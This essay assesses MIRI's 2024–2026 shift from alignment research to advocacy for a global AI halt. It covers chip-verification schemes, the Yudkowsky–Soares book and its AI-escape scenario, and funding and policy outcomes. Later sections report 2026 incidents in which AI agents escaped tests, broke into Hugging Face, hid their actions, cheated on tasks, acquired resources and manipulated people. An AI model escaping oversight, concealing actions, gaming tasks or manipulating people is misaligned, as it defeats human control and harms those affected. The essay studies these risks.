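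Demski placed most of his hope in "Condensation", a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, who had joined MIRI at about the same time. He hoped it would help define ideas like agency and corrigibility in a way that still holds when a system changes the concepts it uses to describe the world.

Much of the money for this kind of work came from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended that he give $593,000 to Eisenstat's research programme, and $165,000 and $79,000 to two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which supporters had set up partly to raise money for former MIRI researchers. It also recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI itself, most of it as a pledge to match other people's donations.

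MIRI was to receive half of Eisenstat's grant on his programme's behalf, an arrangement that looks much like the sponsorship it had declined to offer the whole team a year earlier. Bourgon and Soares were also among the six evaluators on the fund's main track. That track recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's total, but only $43,000 for one AFFINE project and nothing for the other. The fund did not publish individual evaluators' scores, so these figures do not show what either man thought of his former colleagues' work.

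AFFINE now does more than collect grants. Abram Demski's mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar on alignment theory for thirty people, with Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Richard Ngo among the mentors. The organisers told participants not to attempt anything on which they could make real headway in a month, and to spend the time at whiteboards looking for better ways to state the problem. Participants rated the seminar highly, but as with deconfusion at MIRI, outsiders will have to wait years to learn whether any of this was progress.

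### What a halt is for

MIRI's critics saw a contradiction in closing the team while calling for a halt to AI development. Slow theoretical research is an obvious use for the extra time a halt would provide. One commenter on the announcement asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor work on problems that somebody must solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence. Another wrote that delaying AI by a year achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research in that year.

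Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI's leaders collectively did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. He said MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, and he expected it to sponsor more. It was open both to work that would pay off only during a halt and to work that would help without one. This answers the charge of contradiction, because someone can support research during a halt without supporting Agent Foundations. But Bensinger did not name a programme that MIRI preferred. Another employee, also speaking personally, later wrote under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser that the team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

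The critics' argument is weaker than it looks, because most work that needs a halt can be postponed until one begins. Suppose a theory of alignment needs 30 more years of work, a halt begins in five years, and somebody builds AGI as soon as the halt ends. Researchers who keep working finish in time if the halt lasts at least 25 years, while those who stop now and resume when it begins need it to last at least 30. Continuing therefore makes a difference only if the halt lasts between 25 and 30 years. MIRI also thought a halt was unlikely, and the formula for comparing policy with research weights anything that helps only during a halt by the probability of a halt.

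However, the example depends on the researchers being able to pick up where they left off. Very few people understood this work, and if they took other jobs, a new group might need ten years to reach the same point. Continuing the work would then make the difference if a halt lasted between 25 and 40 years. On this view, keeping the team mattered more for preserving its knowledge than for its next few theorems, and fiscal sponsorship could have preserved that knowledge cheaply.

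Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason to value the theory less, because they wanted people with enhanced intelligence to work on alignment during the halt. If such people could redo ten years of work in one, ten years of work today would save them a year. The objector had anticipated this and thought MIRI should want to give them as much prior work as possible, but a year's head start is a small gain in a halt that must last decades.

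Enhancement raises a similar problem. In the comments on MIRI's January update, one reader worried that even the kindest person, if copied onto a computer, made superhuman and left to run for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident. The replies were that someone so capable would also be much better at avoiding mistakes, and that people could enhance many minds slowly so that none gets far ahead. The worried reader doubted that minds smarter than one's own would be easy to control. At each step, people would have to decide whether to trust somebody smarter than themselves. Demski studies a similar question, so a plan that relies on enhancement may need his answer before there are any enhanced people to help find one.

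MIRI may also have been wrong about how long the theory would take. One person drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that this research should be ready for a period in which AI could speed it up. By 2026 that period had arguably begun. AFFINE quoted Demski as saying that Anthropic's AI model Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" in letting him keep making progress. AFFINE expected AI to be better at solving precisely stated problems than at finding the right problem to state, which is most of deconfusion. Faster mathematics therefore only partly answers MIRI's doubts, and the same advances in AI leave less time to use it.

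The open letter's author never published it. After talking to the team, he decided that the researchers would be better off in an institution that believed in their work, where they could choose their own topics and control their own budget. Others thought that MIRI could now be as controversial as it liked without embarrassing the mathematicians, who could apply to funders that disliked its politics. These are good reasons for separation, but the team needed somewhere to go. In the summer of 2024 no such institution existed, and AFFINE at first raised only small sums. MIRI could have kept the team under fiscal sponsorship until a new home existed, and Demski would probably have lost less of the year.

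Gretta Duleba managed MIRI's new communications team for about a year and a half, as she recalled in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*. At the start of 2026, she left to study alignment full-time with the independent researcher John Wentworth. She still supported the policy work, but she wrote that nobody wanted to halt AI forever, so people would eventually need a technical solution.

### Bluntness as a strategy

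MIRI had published Duleba's communications strategy in May 2024, shortly before the closure. Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until they were willing, MIRI asked governments and AI companies to build the off-switch.

Duleba expected most AI bills to become ineffective compromises, because politicians form coalitions by trading concessions. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they really understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children".

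MIRI's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff. Some of them could not judge MIRI's claims themselves, so it also wanted to reach the people they turn to for advice, especially those with national security experience. It did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It wanted the general public to call for regulation, since elected politicians want to please voters. Most of the material would be introductory, but MIRI meant to keep arguing with technical people too, because only they could hold it to a high standard.

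Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to build credibility and avoid losing it by sounding strange. She rejected the advice for three reasons. Many organisations were already taking the cautious approach, and she said that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public, so almost no one was speaking candidly. Audiences were tired of ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, MIRI was asking for such drastic measures that only the full message could justify them. She accepted that people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, and that newcomers to politics would make mistakes.

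The team divided its output into "rock", meaning books, websites and other work that stays useful for years, and "wave", meaning interviews and social media posts that follow the news. For example, someone might hear of the danger on a talk show, look up MIRI's website, read a book and then follow MIRI online, where regular posts would keep the subject in mind. MIRI decided to start with rock, and was exploring a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

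Duleba also said the team would leave organising protests to others, though some staff joined protests in their own time. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy already limited what MIRI could do, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

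Finding staff was the main obstacle. Duleba wanted people who wrote very well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook, and few people did all three. The first recruits included Mitchell Howe, a longtime supporter who had worked in education, and Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer.

### Objections to bluntness

Duleba's best point is that MIRI could add something to the debate by asking for strong measures, since few others were doing so. If ten groups are already asking for modest rules, an eleventh changes little. But her argument about compromise is hard to reconcile with MIRI's January update, in which Bourgon hoped that limited early measures would set precedents for stronger ones, and the off-switch is itself a compromise. The two positions are consistent only if MIRI can distinguish compromises that make a later halt easier from those that merely look like action,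 and Duleba did not say how it would.

Some readers thought MIRI was neglecting the experts it would need. One predicted that if Congress ever held hearings on a shutdown, the AI companies would look for the most credible witnesses against it, and might find them among alignment researchers who had grown annoyed with MIRI. He named Alex Turner, who had commented on the 2018 non-publication policy as a doctoral student, under the name TurnTrout. He added that if the technical community thought MIRI discredited, many researchers would respond to an American ban by taking jobs abroad. He wanted MIRI to plan its communication with technical people as carefully as its communication with the public.

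Another reader replied that MIRI should spend its limited time on policymakers, who ask different questions from people who have argued about alignment for years. He agreed that MIRI had produced little for its size. His priorities are sensible, but Duleba herself had said that some politicians cannot judge the arguments unaided. Those politicians will ask experts, and MIRI had decided that it could manage without most experts.

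The first critic also doubted that advocacy could matter much. He expected a shutdown only after some alarming incident had convinced nearly everyone, and people might then act without MIRI's help. But alarmed governments would still have to choose what to do. They could as easily pass a rule to prevent that particular accident as halt the field, and a group that had already explained the wider danger might affect the choice.

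Other complaints were about tone. A reader of the January update found Yudkowsky's TIME article unprofessional and hoped he would learn from Bourgon, who had come across as grounded and reasonable on a politics podcast. In the comments on the 2025 fundraiser, a harsher critic accused MIRI's senior people of answering disagreement with contempt, which he thought would hurt an advocacy group even more than a research group. A MIRI employee had argued with him there at length, and another reader praised the employee's explanations. Duleba's reasons support being frank about the danger but not being rude to critics, and a listener who encounters both may not distinguish between them.

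### A team for technical governance

Lisa Thiergart had dissented from the January strategy because she wanted more research in support of regulation. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced the Technical Governance Team, which would do that research. The team then consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, a member of the research group that Soares had mentored, and planned to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year.

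The team would look for rules that keep working as AI approaches and passes human ability. It would also study the weaknesses of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. MIRI said the team focused less on law, economics and the design of institutions.

Much of the team's early output was advice to governments. MIRI reported that by mid-May the team had answered three requests for comment: one from an American agency on models whose weights anyone can download, one from the White House budget office on how the government should buy AI, and one from the United Nations on its interim report about governing AI. In June, MIRI reported that the team had also commented on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, and on a proposal by Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. The list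 does not show whether officials acted on any of these comments.

### How rivals could check on each other

The team's most substantial work of 2024 dealt with the later steps towards a halt. The public's reaction in 2023 had shown almost nothing about those steps. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) in effect asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an AI agreement. They assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Good checks should make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long.

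Governments would first have to know where the AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and chips are easy to hide once governments lose track of them. Under the simplest method, each country declares its data centres and chips, and foreign inspectors visit, check a random sample and install cameras. Countries could start this immediately, although nobody has kept a central record of the millions of chips that already exist.

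A chip could also report its own location. A server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers can narrow down the area. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. If a government extracts the key, another device can answer while the chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand such an attack and thought that better ones would take at least two years. A faster option was to add a secure processor to existing chips, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They guessed that this would take one or two years to develop and another to produce and fit.

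Inspectors must then confirm that nobody is using the known chips for a large training run. A data centre can keep a record of what its chips do, and inspectors can repeat some of the recorded jobs on computers that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain. That is too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million chip-hours, but fourteen such data centres would together leave enough. Scher and Thiergart worried about this because engineers were getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites.

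One remedy they thought especially promising was for inspectors to let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A model answering questions sends out little more than text, but chips that train a model together must keep sharing corrections to its adjustable values. With 100 billion values at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at one megabyte a second. A thousand-word answer would take less than a hundredth of a second. Better methods of compressing the corrections, or of sharing them less often, would weaken the limit.

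Countries might also want to test each other's models. The tester would need to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and the owner would need to be sure that nobody could steal it. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, which could compare the tested model with the deployed one. Even if both problems were solved, nobody yet knew how to test for many of the properties that matter. Scher and Thiergart also recommended interviews and whistleblower protections, which need no new technology.

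Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the methods they described required years of development, but inspectors with enough access can replace much of the missing technology. Governments seldom grant rivals that much access. Scher and Thiergart assumed political will like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide, and they left out how to punish violators. Their work therefore makes a halt look more practicable for governments that already want one, but gives little evidence about whether governments will want one. It supports the off-switch more directly, since secure chips take years to develop.

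They also chose limits on large training runs partly because these are easier to discuss than danger itself. If better algorithms let people train a dangerous model with fewer chips, the limit has to fall and inspectors have to watch more places. They left more ambitious goals, including a global pause, for later work, and the team went on to draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Others were also working on verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report based on existing literature and 18 interviews with experts, found that the field had still not examined many implementation questions in detail.

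### Lobbying and money

MIRI did some work in Washington, within the legal limit on lobbying by charities. Most charities can choose to have this limit set by a fixed scale based on their spending. An organisation that spends $5.6 million a year can spend about $430,000 of it on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Answering an agency's request for comments and telling people that superintelligence would kill them do not generally count as lobbying. The limit therefore restricted MIRI's dealings with Congress much more than it restricted the strategy Duleba had described.

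A lack of money did not force MIRI to close the Agent Foundations team either. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It forecast spending of between $6.5 million and $7 million for 2025. It had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped it because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well.

MIRI was less sure about funding for later years because it did not know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for advocacy. Its new case to donors was simpler to explain and the subject was better known, but MIRI would have to cut its plans drastically if donations fell short. It asked for early gifts partly to learn how much support to expect.

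One reader complained that the update contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done that year and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of the communications team conceded the point. Much of the year had gone into hiring, training, moving to a larger office and long projects that MIRI had not yet announced. The employee thought donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year.

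## 2025–2026: what the advocacy produced and how its premises held up

MIRI's main project of 2025 was the short book for general readers that it had been considering the year before. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September. They argue that a superintelligence built by any company or country with anything like present methods will pursue something other than what its makers wanted, and everyone on Earth will die. In their illustrative story, an AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on machines nobody is watching, and eventually releases a virus.

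A long online supplement discusses objections that the book treats briefly or leaves out, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing will absorb human values. MIRI had also put a free introduction to its case, *The Problem*, on its website in February, and reposted it on LessWrong in August. In it, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

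The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views. According to MIRI, journalists were often polarised, and producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general and several former directors at the White House National Security Council. The general and the former directors matter most for MIRI's strategy, because in 2024 it had set out to reach the people policymakers ask for advice, especially those with national security experience. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor was surprised that so many people with that experience endorsed the book, since they had previously been very quiet on the subject. He thought the book dismissed some safety strategies too confidently, but called its first part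 essential for anyone not yet worried.

### The draft agreement

When the book came out, MIRI put a tentative treaty on its website. Its governance team developed this into *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI. Its members would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

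The ban on research would help stop better algorithms from undermining the cap, a problem that Scher and Thiergart had noted in 2024. It is also the hardest part to check. Inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but a better training method may begin as an idea on a whiteboard. The ban might well have covered MIRI's own search for an alternative to gradient descent.

The team thought the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but accepted that governments lacked the political will. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a newsletter, said the draft demonstrated that a global halt is possible. A companion paper compared four ways governments might respond as AI overtakes people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI had already been asking for a halt for more than a year, so this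 conclusion is weak evidence for anyone who does not already share MIRI's assumptions.

At the end of 2025, MIRI admitted that it was only beginning to work on specifics. It still had to establish which laws a legislature could pass now to monitor chips, and what each option would cost. A sympathetic senator therefore could not introduce MIRI's treaty as a bill. The team's other work that year was mostly advice. It took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and Aaron Scher spoke about verification to the scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

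### The projects of 2026

In 2024 MIRI decided to begin with lasting work, such as books, and leave commentary on the news for later. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary every day. StopWatch also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will stay for the argument about extinction. In an article in The Hill, MIRI asked the American government to lead a global halt. It also published a memo collecting statements in which Chinese officials and prominent figures said they were willing to coordinate on AI. The memo is a response to people who assume that China would never take part, but such statements, like the signatures of company heads in 2023, involve little commitment.

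MIRI now asks supporters to press their representatives for an "urgent, international pause" and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge. This threshold is sensible because nobody has to risk turning up almost alone, and it fits the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky described in 2017.

In November MIRI began an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, with plans for cinema ads and outdoor ads in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, doubted that the campaign would persuade anyone new. Its video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten everything people love. It stirs feelings about extinction and then asks viewers to oppose superintelligence, without connecting the two. Someone replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. For those people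 a reminder may be enough. But MIRI had argued in 2024 that only the full message could justify demands as drastic as its own, and viewers have to visit a website to get that message.

Soares has not softened his part of the message. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that he thought it more than 50% likely that humanity had less than a decade left, though he did not think this was inevitable. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he also said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if the centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. Three years earlier, MIRI's communications manager had called Yudkowsky's sentence about air strikes a mistake in wording.

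### What can be traced to MIRI

Some results are clearly connected to MIRI. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username). MIRI reported that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It did not name them or describe anything they had done as a result, and it conceded that action remained to be seen. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson ended a public debate, in which Soares was one of six panellists, by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

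ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the same danger, reports results that are easier to check. It says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and that more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign. The public support is better evidence of influence than the briefings, because a politician who gives it takes a small political risk. MIRI has published no comparable count, though it hoped to hire someone in 2026 to measure which of its communications worked.

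The most important political result is much harder to attribute. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

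This is close to what MIRI wants a national government to do, but MIRI was one of many groups trying to influence the same politicians. Sanders had held a forum on the existential threat from AI in April and cited warnings from many experts there. Eight days before introducing the bill, he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a project of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. MIRI may have influenced some of these people years earlier, but several would probably have reached similar views without it.

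In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares told the podcast interviewer Nicholas Thompson that he had advised Coxon to consider organising his colleagues instead of leaving. The resignation brought MIRI's warnings to a wider audience, and Soares said he was "super glad that he ignored my advice".

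*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a first-person account on a forum for effective altruists, suggests a different kind of influence. The writer had found Yudkowsky's 2022 list intellectually convincing, but the risk had not felt real. The writer later moved towards more moderate views and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. AI systems' behaviour in the summer of 2026 then made the risk feel real. One account is weak evidence, but MIRI had given a similar reason for changing its strategy, that arguments people reject today may be available to them when something goes wrong.

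### The fundraiser

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, and it wanted another $6 million to have two years' spending in reserve. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that individual supporters gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. The $3.4 million total was about 57% of the goal, though MIRI called it the strongest fundraiser in its history.

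A year earlier, MIRI had worried that people who had paid for alignment research might not pay for advocacy. About 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, and 195 new donors gave the rest, roughly $685,000. Many old supporters had evidently accepted the new strategy, but these figures don't include those who stopped giving.

Early in 2026, two large gifts made the shortfall irrelevant. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, gave $10 million. The two gifts came to nearly four times what the fundraiser had raised, and together with it they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. As in 2021, money from a few rich supporters meant that MIRI didn't have to persuade a large number of small donors.

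Some of those smaller donors had asked hard questions in the discussion of the appeal. One wanted to know which of MIRI's projects had been "home runs", how MIRI could tell, and why a rational donor should choose it over other charities. The donor pointed out that Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force also change their projects often but still have to answer questions like these.

An employee replied that MIRI was looking for donors willing to pay for a range of unusual experiments, most of which would fail, and that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less. The employee personally considered the book a clear success. The lessons from past projects were that each needs an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that smaller, better-defined projects work out more often. The employee also thought staff were fairly well calibrated when they privately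 estimated a project's chance of working, but could offer no comparison that would help an outsider judge the next projects.

This answer is candid, but it doesn't meet the challenge. The book succeeded in that many people bought it and heard about it. The donor was asking whether that brings a halt any closer, and the employee assumes that it does. If MIRI's private estimates are well calibrated, it could easily do better by publishing them before each project starts and scoring them afterwards, as Soares did with the research forecasts he released in 2017.

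### Whether governments can be moved

In the first half of 2026, MIRI's hope that advocacy could move governments had little official support. In January, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called winning the AI arms race key to American security (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). Sanders said in April that there had been "no serious discussion" of the existential threat in the Senate. In June, President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models, but companies could choose whether to take part (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Public interest seemed to have declined too. A podcast introduced its guest, Soares, as somebody who had kept worrying after everyone else moved on (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*).

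That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Politicians and companies began to discuss slowing AI development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the September bill came amid calls for a pause from industry and government. MIRI counted more than a thousand AI company employees among those asking for a possible slowdown. World leaders raised the subject at the United Nations, and the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, linked to Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House.

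No state has agreed to halt, however. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of AI companies. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination at the UN but said the situation required practical solutions. MIRI's main reason for encouragement was the change since 2023, when it had gained attention but there was no sign of how governments would respond. By the autumn of 2026 there was at least a bill to debate and a diplomatic channel between the two countries that its draft treaty depends on.

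MIRI's fallback proposal has won more support than the halt itself. In June Anthropic endorsed making it possible to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, which is much like MIRI's off-switch. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reported that RAND, a research organisation, had advised the American government to keep its options open, partly by building technology to verify possible agreements. Neither needed to accept MIRI's view of the danger to recommend this. But supporting an off-switch does not commit a company to using it. Fortune (2026) reported that both laboratories had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, yet OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

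These events support one part of MIRI's 2023 reasoning better than another. Governments were easier to interest than MIRI had assumed in 2021 and 2022, but the sudden change followed the incidents more closely than anything MIRI published. If accidents are the main reason governments change their minds, advocates can still affect what governments do next, and a bill that is already drafted may be more useful for that than another million views.

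They may also have very little time. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thought superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 if nobody slowed down. He relied heavily on a November report by METR, an independent evaluator, about how far AI had automated research at Anthropic. He argued that in many of the cases where companies fail to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause within 6 to 12 months, and that most people doing non-technical safety work were not pursuing anything likely to produce results by then. He recommended pressuring the companies or California, and turning to Congress and the Trump administration only if there was an incident about ten times as severe as the summer's.

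MIRI's treaty is probably too slow by that standard, but MIRI wants an international pause because a pause in one company or state leaves everyone else free to continue. People who favour slowing down disagree about which kind of pause to seek first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended asking developers to stop unilaterally. The blogger Scott Alexander supported a global pause but objected to making unilateral stopping the main demand. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposed a combination on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States would pause first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Under this plan, an early domestic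 pause would be useful even if no treaty was ready, and MIRI's draft would become useful in the negotiation.

### Whether alignment still looks out of reach

MIRI's other belief in 2023 was that nobody would solve alignment in time. One of the clearest statements supporting it came from Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's alignment research leads. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reported that, after Coxon resigned, Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger had previously worked at MIRI, where he helped write its most influential paper on trained systems with unintended goals.

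The incidents resembled what MIRI had predicted. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. In their anniversary review, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that agents had been getting loose inside OpenAI since May and coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They said the public learned only in August, partly from METR's investigation, how much worse matters were than OpenAI had first implied. They also described a similar incident in July, in which Anthropic's AI manipulated people. Soares and Fallenstein had warned of such behaviour in 2014.

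The attempts at concealment are somewhat relevant to Yudkowsky's 2023 argument with Matthew Barnett about GPT-4's grasp of human values. If the agents hid what they had done because they could predict that people would object, that would fit Yudkowsky's reply that predicting approval is different from caring about it. But training can also reward concealment because it works, even if the agent has no grasp of human values. The incidents do not count against Barnett either, since he had accepted that GPT-4 did not solve the problem of making an AI care.

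Over the summer, AI systems misbehaved seriously while they were still too weak, as far as anyone knows, to do lasting damage, and outsiders were able to investigate. In this respect, events went much more as Paul Christiano had expected than as Yudkowsky had. Soares himself said the Hugging Face incident gave him hope, because people could see parts of his argument borne out without a catastrophe. Developers now have real failures to study, but it is as uncertain as it was in 2022 whether a remedy that works on these systems will work on one that could defeat everyone.

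Clara Collier raised another objection in her review of the book for Asterisk magazine. In his early writing, Yudkowsky imagined hand-built systems and was sceptical of neural networks, yet he and Soares had reached the same conclusions about systems that developers train on human writing. Collier thought this training might weaken their argument, because it gives a system human values and ways of thinking. A MIRI employee answered that the type of system had never been central to the case. The employee gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that it will beat a human, even though nobody can predict the middle of the game. The employee also thought that growing systems instead of designing them made alignment harder, because their makers understand them less.

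A reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy had defended this sort of reasoning with the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from watching birds that people would fly, though he knew nothing about engines. The comparison supports the belief that superintelligence is possible, but it is much weaker support for claims about what a superintelligence would want. Stockfish is certain to beat a person because its programmers built it to win, whereas Collier had asked whether a machine trained on human writing would oppose people at all. The incidents of 2026 suggest that such training does not guarantee good behaviour, but they cannot show that every superintelligence would be hostile.

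The chess comparison has a second weakness. Kaveh (2026), a physicist, accepted in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that a misaligned superintelligence might exist but doubted that it could kill everyone soon. He argued that moving enough material to build a civilisation of machines would take a long time, and that secretly preparing a simultaneous attack around the world would be logistically impossible. He was criticising a scenario in which an AI first covers the land with factories, so his point about materials applies less to the virus in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which copies itself. Even if he is right, people could lose control of AI without dying out, and that would still be a reason for MIRI's policy, though a weaker one than its book gives.

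Amodei's case against MIRI matters most in practice because he can act on it. He believes that people can build AI safely, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland took him to mean that the right choices, mainly an American slowdown, could make the risk very small. But Lifland thought this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei's belief is compatible with Hubinger's admission, since a problem can be soluble before anybody has a plan for solving it. But if superintelligence is two years away, Anthropic has only that long to find, test and apply a plan.

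AI might help with that work. After an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, MIRI published a memo about the result, and its June newsletter presented the result as a lesson about what AI could now do. Demski's colleagues at AFFINE were more hopeful about similar progress, because faster mathematics also speeds up the theory that MIRI had given up on as too slow. Lifland had called the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". He did not think that, even with such help, people were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.
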